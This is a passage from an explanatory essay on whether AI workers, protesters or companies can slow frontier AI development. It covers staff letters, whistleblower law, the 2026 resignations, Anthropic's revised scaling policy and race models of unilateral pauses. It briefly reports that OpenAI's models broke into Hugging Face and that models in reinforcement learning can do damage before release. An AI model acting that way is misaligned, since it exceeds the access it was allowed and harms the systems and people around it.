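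The signers made up less than 5 percent of the workforce, a smaller share than signed "Pacing the Frontier" at Anthropic on its first day. But they asked their own management for something it could do alone and at little cost. Press reports valued the contract at $9 million or more, while Google's parent company took in over $100 billion a year. Google also needed AI specialists, who could easily find work elsewhere. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the letter probably affected who did the work more than whether it was done. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

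OpenAI's staff had much more power when they acted together in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One researcher can usually be replaced, so a threat from nine-tenths of the staff, whom OpenAI could not replace in a week, was much harder to ignore. Altman was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

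However, this letter restored a chief executive against the wishes of the board, the only body that could overrule him. It did not call for safer or slower development. The staff were also protecting their own money, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving. Far fewer people might join a mass threat to leave unless OpenAI paused training, because it would put that money at risk.

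Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, refused to sign. By his account, which the blog post *OpenAI #8* summarises, he had also written a memo about poor security, and OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a serious security incident. The company fired him in 2024 for leaking information that he says was not secret. *OpenAI #8* warns that this is only his side, but OpenAI had not responded more than a week after he published it.

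### A refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a reporter that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle highly capable AI responsibly, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. OpenAI's exit agreement banned former staff from ever criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox, in a passage that Willison reproduced.

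Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a discussion started by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, he estimated that the equity had made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it or what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report, telling former employees on 23 May 2024 that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore did not have to lose the shares he had been ready to give up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual.

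This change is easier to trace to individuals than almost any effect attributed to the open letters about AI, because OpenAI reversed a specific written policy days after it was exposed. Kokotajlo deserves only part of the credit, since Piper obtained the documents and the departures of better-known colleagues that month had drawn reporters to the subject. Altman also said that the company had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. The new terms changed what former employees could say about OpenAI but had no direct effect on how it trained models.

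They did make it easier for others to speak. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to ban criticism over risk, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. Six signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

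The signers' main leverage was their inside knowledge, but they shared little of it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. The signers said that confidentiality agreements, which they were also protesting, prevented them from giving details. But legislators cannot investigate an unspecified danger, so the letter was more effective as an argument for protecting whistleblowers than as a warning.

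In July 2024 a group of senators sent Altman questions about safety and employment practices, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office (2024). William Saunders, who had signed the employees' open letter, testified to the Senate that September. In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own, and he asked for independent oversight. Neither the senators' questions nor the testimony is known to have delayed a model.

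### Protest from outside

People who do not work for an AI company cannot withhold their labour from it or reveal its secrets, but some have protested. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that it stop its work on advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week, Sheremet after a little over two, and Reichstadter after about a month.

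Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gave the hunger strikers what they asked for. The strikers won press coverage, and nobody could accuse them of protesting for money. But a hunger strike puts pressure on a company mainly through public sympathy, and too few people were paying attention for either company to lose much by waiting. The London strikers' demand for a conditional promise was still sensible, because it asked Google DeepMind to give up much less than an immediate halt would have.

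### The departures of 2026

OpenAI lost several senior people concerned with safety in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also names Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Zvi, in *OpenAI*, listed seven safety researchers who had left in an earlier wave, in the six months to May 2024.

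Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that August. If he is right, the threat of resignations had some influence on the pace of development. But he is an outsider, and OpenAI's managers had other reasons to pause, including the Hugging Face break-in. People also leave jobs for many reasons, so the four people listed may not all have left in protest.

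On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

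Coxon told Axios that he expected competitive pressure to make AI companies cut corners, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He did not reveal a secret or accuse the company of a particular offence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) suggests that his resignation had more effect than earlier ones with similar warnings because a senior colleague confirmed what he said within hours. That colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

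Coxon had shown he would give up money for his view, which made it hard to dismiss his post as marketing. Hubinger was still doing the work, so nobody could dismiss him as a bitter former employee. Coxon's leaving and Hubinger's speaking out while still employed seem to have reinforced each other, and neither man could have supplied both kinds of evidence alone.

Congress reacted quickly but did little at first. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). They proposed a special session, a committee on AI, a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. But Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought such extreme predictions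 usually damage a person's credibility.

The News International credits Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, behind one safety bill. That seems to overstate its effect, because the article appeared four days after his post, and senators rarely negotiate and draft a bill that quickly. He may have helped to speed the bill up. He was also due to testify before New York's city council in October at the request of its speaker, who was considering a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

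His effect on public opinion is also hard to isolate, partly because his audience was already worried. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after the post, but notes that chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. OpenAI had also released a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

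### Should a worried researcher stay?

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but made different choices. Coxon thought researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He was no longer willing to work on those terms.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written one of the fullest defences of working inside an AI company, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to help write Anthropic's guidelines for the character and behaviour of its model, Claude. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that Anthropic has no adequate plan for superintelligence.

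He joined because he thinks frontier developers can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and warning about it credibly. He expects Anthropic to do enough of them to outweigh its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like. He argues that even if he is wrong about the company, a particular safety researcher there may still do more good than harm. He also wants people to learn how to make AI safe, because most proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that work.

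The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "No" to anyone considering a job at a frontier developer. It argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems unsolved. Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as people wanted, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

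80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) accepts that this method arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk overall. It is wary of jobs whose main effect is to make AI more powerful, and rejects the excuse that someone else would do them anyway. The charity and the essay therefore mostly agree about capabilities researchers like Coxon, but disagree about safety researchers.

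The essay also argues that such people probably can't steer a company. They would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. It notes that many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff left. Carlsmith partly agrees. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, so his argument depends mainly on safety measures the company can afford. Google could also afford its concession over Maven.

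Some people stay to raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. The essay objects that senior staff will know the most, that a whistleblower gets only one chance, and that the evidence may never look conclusive to outsiders. Coxon's case supports only some of this, because a junior researcher reached over 100 million people without secret evidence, but it took a senior colleague to make his warning hard to ignore.

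A respected safety researcher may also give the company a reputation it doesn't deserve. Carlsmith tried to limit this by publishing his criticisms of Anthropic before he started. One reader replied that his essay read "as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and suggested that he work towards an international treaty instead. Carlsmith thinks insiders can support restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation. That may be true, but his critic is right that he says little about what he could have achieved as a full-time campaigner. He deliberately left his other career options out of the essay.

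Gradual accommodation is harder to guard against, because people may not notice it. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change a person's views through social pressure as well as good arguments, and that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should. Carlsmith had published his main views before joining. He also got permission to write freely about everything except his own work at the company, and says that if he finds he can't write freely, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

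Carlsmith accepted equity, however. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone in his role should stand to lose "huge sums of money" if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith had acknowledged the risk and planned to keep his finances comfortable even if the shares lost value. He could then afford to leave, but that would not remove the temptation to view the company's choices favorably.

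The argument for staying is most convincing for someone whose work clearly reduces risk, who would be hard to replace, and who has told people outside the company what would make them quit. It is much weaker for a capabilities researcher who hopes to become influential later.

### What the law protects

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)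 reports that all three feared their dismissal would discourage others from raising concerns. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

Ordinary whistleblower law would not cover many warnings about AI, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. "A Right to Warn" criticized this gap in 2024, when few laws addressed the risks it raised. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53, and they may also report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident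 of certain kinds.

A frontier developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The letter's signers had asked for an anonymous channel, but a California bill introduced four months before their letter had already proposed legal protection for whistleblowers.

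SB 53 protects reports only if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, SB 53 might not protect him, though it could if OpenAI really fired him for warning his managers. The law would not have covered Coxon's post on X either, and as a pretraining researcher he may not have been an employee it protects. It also appears not to cover contractors.

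The law leaves a good deal of financial pressure in place. A person who resigns in protest normally loses any unvested shares, as Coxon did, and this does not count as retaliation. Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. A foreign worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country, and a lawsuit takes much longer than that. Confidentiality terms still apply to most conversations with the press and with researchers at other companies.

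### When one person's act has mattered

In the successful cases, the employer could grant the request on its own. Google could let a contract lapse, and OpenAI could rewrite its exit terms, without waiting for a rival or a government. Neither change hurt the company much compared with the bad publicity it was facing. Stopping frontier training would hurt a company far more, and no individual or group of staff has clearly persuaded one to do it.

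These individuals also needed other people to act on what they had started. Kokotajlo's refusal might have remained a private sacrifice if a journalist had not obtained the documents, and Coxon's post might have faded from attention like earlier resignations if Hubinger had stayed silent. A researcher planning to leave can improve her chances of having an effect by finding out beforehand which colleagues will confirm her account and which reporter or legislator can use it.

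Specific evidence helps as well, especially when the aim is to change a policy. Kokotajlo's case involved a written agreement that anyone could read and OpenAI could amend. Coxon gave a general warning, and politicians responded with a dozen different ideas. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a safety test could give a regulator something to investigate, and in California she may have legal protection if testing is part of her job. If she has only a fear shared by thousands of colleagues, she will probably achieve more by persuading some of them to act with her.

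## Is the world safer if one company stops alone?

An engineer who wants training to stop has to persuade other people, but the chief executive of a frontier developer can order it with the board's support. This would be a unilateral pause, meaning one that does not depend on what other developers do. It would certainly change what that company does, but it is much less clear whether it would lower the risk, because competitors would still be training.

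### Anthropic's argument against stopping alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The policy specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

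Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains the promise to pause. Anthropic reasons that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If one stops to build safeguards while others keep training and releasing models without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, and repeated both the argument and the caveat in July in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

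The argument against stopping alone holds only if rivals are close enough to take the lead, less careful than the company that stops, and able to keep up their speed without it. The company must also be unable to do useful safety research from behind, which seems doubtful if the pause is short, because after two months it would still have its staff, its chips and a model near the frontier. After two years, it might be studying models that no longer resemble the dangerous ones, with much less income to pay for the work.

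Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's June 2026 essay for Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and they expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They acknowledge that one laboratory could pause immediately, but say this "accomplishes much less". It would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation they want.

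Stopping alone could do less good than a joint pause without doing harm, and a chief executive could reasonably choose an option that does a little good. But Favaro and Clark also warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, so Anthropic has not dropped its stronger claim.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

The February policy replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors, set out in its Appendix A.

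| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
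| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Since July, a model has counted as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Neither promise to delay applies to weaker models. Anthropic does promise to keep its existing safeguards against biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would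 pause if it failed to keep them.

Suppose three companies, including Anthropic, build highly capable models within a month of each other, and one of the other two is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so it has not promised to delay in this case. This is close to the race that worries people most, and many of them thought the 2023 promise covered it.

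Even in the situations the appendix covers, Anthropic may not know enough to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says it is very hard for the company to know what safeguards its competitors have or how capable their unreleased models are. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes these commitments as a way to signal intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem. He expects both their benefits and their drawbacks to be fairly small.

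### Did Anthropic give up its red line?

Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had dropped its "core safety commitment" and might be moving away from its founding principles, as OpenAI had. The criticism is partly fair, because a promise to stop matters most when competitors are racing and a lot of money is at stake, and Anthropic now reserves the right to continue under those conditions. One executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

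But the old promise was never unconditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund still think the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The critics therefore seem right about what Anthropic led people to expect.

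Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation in its announcement of the new policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some safeguards planned for later models were also more than any one company could achieve alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against theft by the most capable states.

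Karnofsky adds that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If finding a model dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff have a reason to find it safe. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to do so, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it. This is a real problem, but it arises with any costly safety rule that a company applies to itself. A company could fix it by letting an outsider decide whether a model is too dangerous.

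Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still see a drawback. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, but they expect a report that admits unacceptable risk and defends the model's release to cause much less alarm than a pause would. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Amodei has since gone some way towards this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei has proposed a federal law with compulsory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

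### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

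Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − g. Winning this way is worth about s − g to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays whenever s is greater than g ÷ e. To stay in front, the leader must limit its own safety to

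s = g ÷ e

or to 1 if the result is larger. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the gap is only 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

More rivals can raise the risk of disaster because they make a close second more likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. AI companies share some of this information when they publish benchmark scores within days of a release.

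The model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. A leader that pauses and then resumes has lost some of its lead, so it returns to a closer race and takes fewer precautions. But if one of two teams leaves for good, the other has nobody to beat and can choose full safety. If the leader leaves a race of three or more, the new leader's lead is on average as large as the old one's, so the average risk does not change. All the teams in this model respond to pressure in the same way, whereas Anthropic's argument must also assume that some developers would be more careless than others in the same position.

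### When would a lone pause pay?

Suppose there are two companies. If the careful one leads when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5 percent. If its rival leads, the risk is 15 percent. The careful company has a 60 percent chance of leading, so the total risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

If the careful company pauses alone, its chance of leading falls to 20 percent and the total becomes

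0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

So far, this is Anthropic's argument in numbers. But the rival might pause too, and suppose a joint pause would bring the risk down to 4 percent. If q is the chance that the rival follows, the careful company should pause when

4q + 13(1 − q) < 9

which means when q is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. All of these inputs are invented, and changing them can move the answer a long way.

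| Change to the example | Risk without a pause | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of the rival following needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 13% | Above 44% |
| The pause is short and leaves a 50% chance of leading | 9% | 10% | Above 17% |
| The companies are almost equally careful (10% and 12%) | 10.8% | 11.6% | Above 11% |
| The rival becomes more reckless once ahead (20%) | 9% | 17% | Above 62% |
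| Safety research from the pause cuts the rival's risk to 10% | 9% | 9% | Any chance at all |

A short pause seems to have little downside, but a short joint pause would probably also achieve less. If the joint pause reduced the risk only to 8 percent, the required chance would be 50 percent instead of 17 percent.

Whether stopping alone makes the world safer depends largely on how much more careful the company is than its rival, and nobody has measured that. If the two are about equally careful, it hardly matters which one leads, and even a modest chance that stopping will bring about a joint pause justifies it.

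The number of rivals matters too. If the benefit requires two rivals to follow and they decide independently, each would need to be 67 percent likely to follow. With three rivals, the figure is 76 percent.

### How long can a leader stop?

A rough estimate of the time before a paused leader is overtaken is

time = lead ÷ rival's rate of progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, while the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point lead equaled a little over four months of progress. But about a week later, on 17 November, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

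The trend shows how fast the best released models improve, but not what a competitor has already trained and is about to release. A company that believes it is four months ahead may have no lead. Progress may also speed up, and at 28 points a year, a five-point lead would last two months.

Other estimates also suggest that leads are short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research. This critic expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave very little time for that research.

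Open-weight models also limit how much safer one company can make the world by stopping alone. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If the three-month lag held and the leading company stopped for longer than that, anyone could probably download a model about as capable as the company's own.

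If the leading company stops, however, its rivals may take longer to catch up than its lead suggests, and longer still to pull ahead, because they will have less to copy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Being overtaken matters most close to the point where AI becomes dangerous. If that point is several years away, a company that falls two months behind in 2026 could catch up, or lose its place anyway for other reasons. But if AI systems are about to take over most AI research, a two-month delay might decide who leads from then on.

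### A warning to governments

One argument for stopping anyway is that a pause would be hard to ignore. A company that gives up revenue and market position shows more conviction than one that signs a letter. Suppose a senator again starts at 50 percent, this time on whether a company's leaders have seen serious danger. If she thinks they would be ten times as likely to pause if they had seen it as if they hadn't, a pause should raise her estimate to 91 percent.

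But she may suspect that the company is short of chips or falling behind, and could be calling its troubles a safety pause. If she thinks a pause is only twice as likely when there is serious danger as when there isn't, her estimate rises to just 67 percent. A pause is therefore more convincing from a company that is clearly winning. Karnofsky similarly says that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. He uses this to argue that Anthropic should stay ahead, but it also implies that a company that wants to warn governments should do so before it loses its lead.

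Karnofsky expected in February that a lone pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. Officials would ask for proof of the danger, and the company might be able to show only that it couldn't rule the danger out. That was a fair reading of Washington at the time. By the end of the year, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and members of Congress were asking for restrictions. Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, and Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined him. Karnofsky had said his view depended on the evidence and the political climate, and both now favour a pause more than they did when he wrote.

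### Pressure on rivals

Anthropic said in June that it would stop if others did, and Altman and Hassabis have made similar remarks. If each company is waiting for the rest, one that stops removes part of the others' excuse for continuing. The other companies' staff, customers and governments could then ask why they were still training.

If OpenAI paused alone, the other companies would not necessarily have to stop. Anthropic's condition is that other developers at or near the frontier pause in a way it can verify, so a pause by OpenAI alone would not meet it. The condition might be easier to meet after one company had paused, since the two remaining companies could satisfy each other by stopping together. They would still need to check that both had stopped and be sure that antitrust law allowed the agreement.

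Karnofsky doubts that all the rivals want a joint pause. He says the situation "does not fit the 'prisoner's dilemma' model", in which every company would at least prefer a joint stop to a joint race. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't name them, but Zuckerberg's public arguments against delay suggest that Meta could be one. The chance that every important rival follows within weeks therefore seems well below 44 percent, unless a government applies pressure or the company that pauses publishes alarming evidence.

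Amodei prefers to influence rivals by competing with them. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and other companies copy it to attract staff. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing ahead also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that his method still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind. If so, falling to second place would weaken Anthropic's influence without ending it, and a lone pause would have a smaller downside than the February policy implies.

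### Time for safety work

A company that stops increasing its models' capabilities can move researchers and computing power to safety research. Whether this helps depends on what that research requires. A few weeks might be enough to fix a known flaw, improve monitoring or make a model harder to steal. In November, Anthropic gave reasons like these when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

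A four-month lead would not be enough time for the hardest safeguards. Karnofsky thinks that protecting models from state-backed thieves on the expected timetable could require a pause of years, or an equally drastic limit on the models' use. Nobody knows how long it would take to make sure that a superintelligent AI does what people intend.

The benefit also depends on who uses the results. In the worked example, if the careful company's research cuts only its own risk, from 5 to 2 percent, total risk is still 12.4 percent after a lone pause, because the rival will probably lead. If it instead publishes work that cuts the rival's risk from 15 to 10 percent, total risk is 9 percent, no worse than without a pause. A company that stops alone should therefore work mainly on safeguards that its competitors would adopt, and share them for free.

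### A duty not to take part

Some people would want a company to stop even if stopping raised the total risk. They believe nobody may expose everyone on Earth to a 5 percent chance of death without their consent, whether or not a competitor would do something worse.

In the example, a lone pause raises the total risk from 9 to 13 percentage points. The careful company's own systems account for 3 points without the pause and 1 point with it, while the rival's account for 6 and 12. The pause therefore removes 2 points of risk that the company would cause and adds 6 that it would only fail to prevent. Someone who thinks causing harm is more than three times as bad as failing to prevent it should favor the pause, but someone who counts them equally should favor it only if the rival is likely enough to pause too.

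Anthropic's leaders do not reject this kind of reasoning entirely. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and not only because of its consequences. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

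That last promise fits badly with the argument in the policy. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, careless rivals would presumably carry on and set the pace. Amodei's reason for stopping would then have to be that taking part is wrong, or that the warning might persuade others. Both reasons already have some weight at a risk of 5 or 10 percent, and he does not say how high the risk would have to be for them to justify stopping.

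### Can a company pause only once?

Some opponents of a lone pause say a company can do it only once. If it stops and nobody follows, it loses its lead, its investors lose patience, and governments pay less attention to its next warning. These opponents conclude that the company should save the pause for when the evidence is strongest.

This is plausible for an open-ended halt to all training, but much less plausible for a short pause with a stated purpose and an end date. OpenAI interrupted some of its training in 2026 and still roughly tied with Anthropic in November. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz, so it expects to delay its own work repeatedly. Small delays like these set a company back less, but they also put less pressure on anyone else.

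Repeated pauses could weaken the warning if each ended with nothing to report, but they could strengthen it if the company found and published a specific flaw each time, because its earlier warnings would have proved right.

A company that waits for the best moment to pause risks waiting too long. The evidence may become clear only when AI is already doing most of the research, and by then the company may have no lead left to give up. Karnofsky has a private document describing when he would favor one company pausing alone, and he may publish a version of it. He does not want to turn it into a commitment, because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance. Anthropic could still publish a list of conditions as guidance. Its employees could then compare it with what they see at work, and rivals could say beforehand whether they would pause too.

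## What followed when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026?

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and again in late September. Anthropic paused some of its frontier training for several weeks over the summer. Both companies continued other work, added safeguards and soon released stronger models, and neither fell far behind. The episodes suggest that a frontier developer can stop risky work at short notice and survive. They are weaker evidence about a long pause, because they were brief and narrow, and the two summer pauses probably overlapped.

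### What each company stopped

Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for succeeding. Models often run code or use other software during this stage, so one that behaves badly can do damage before its developer releases it.

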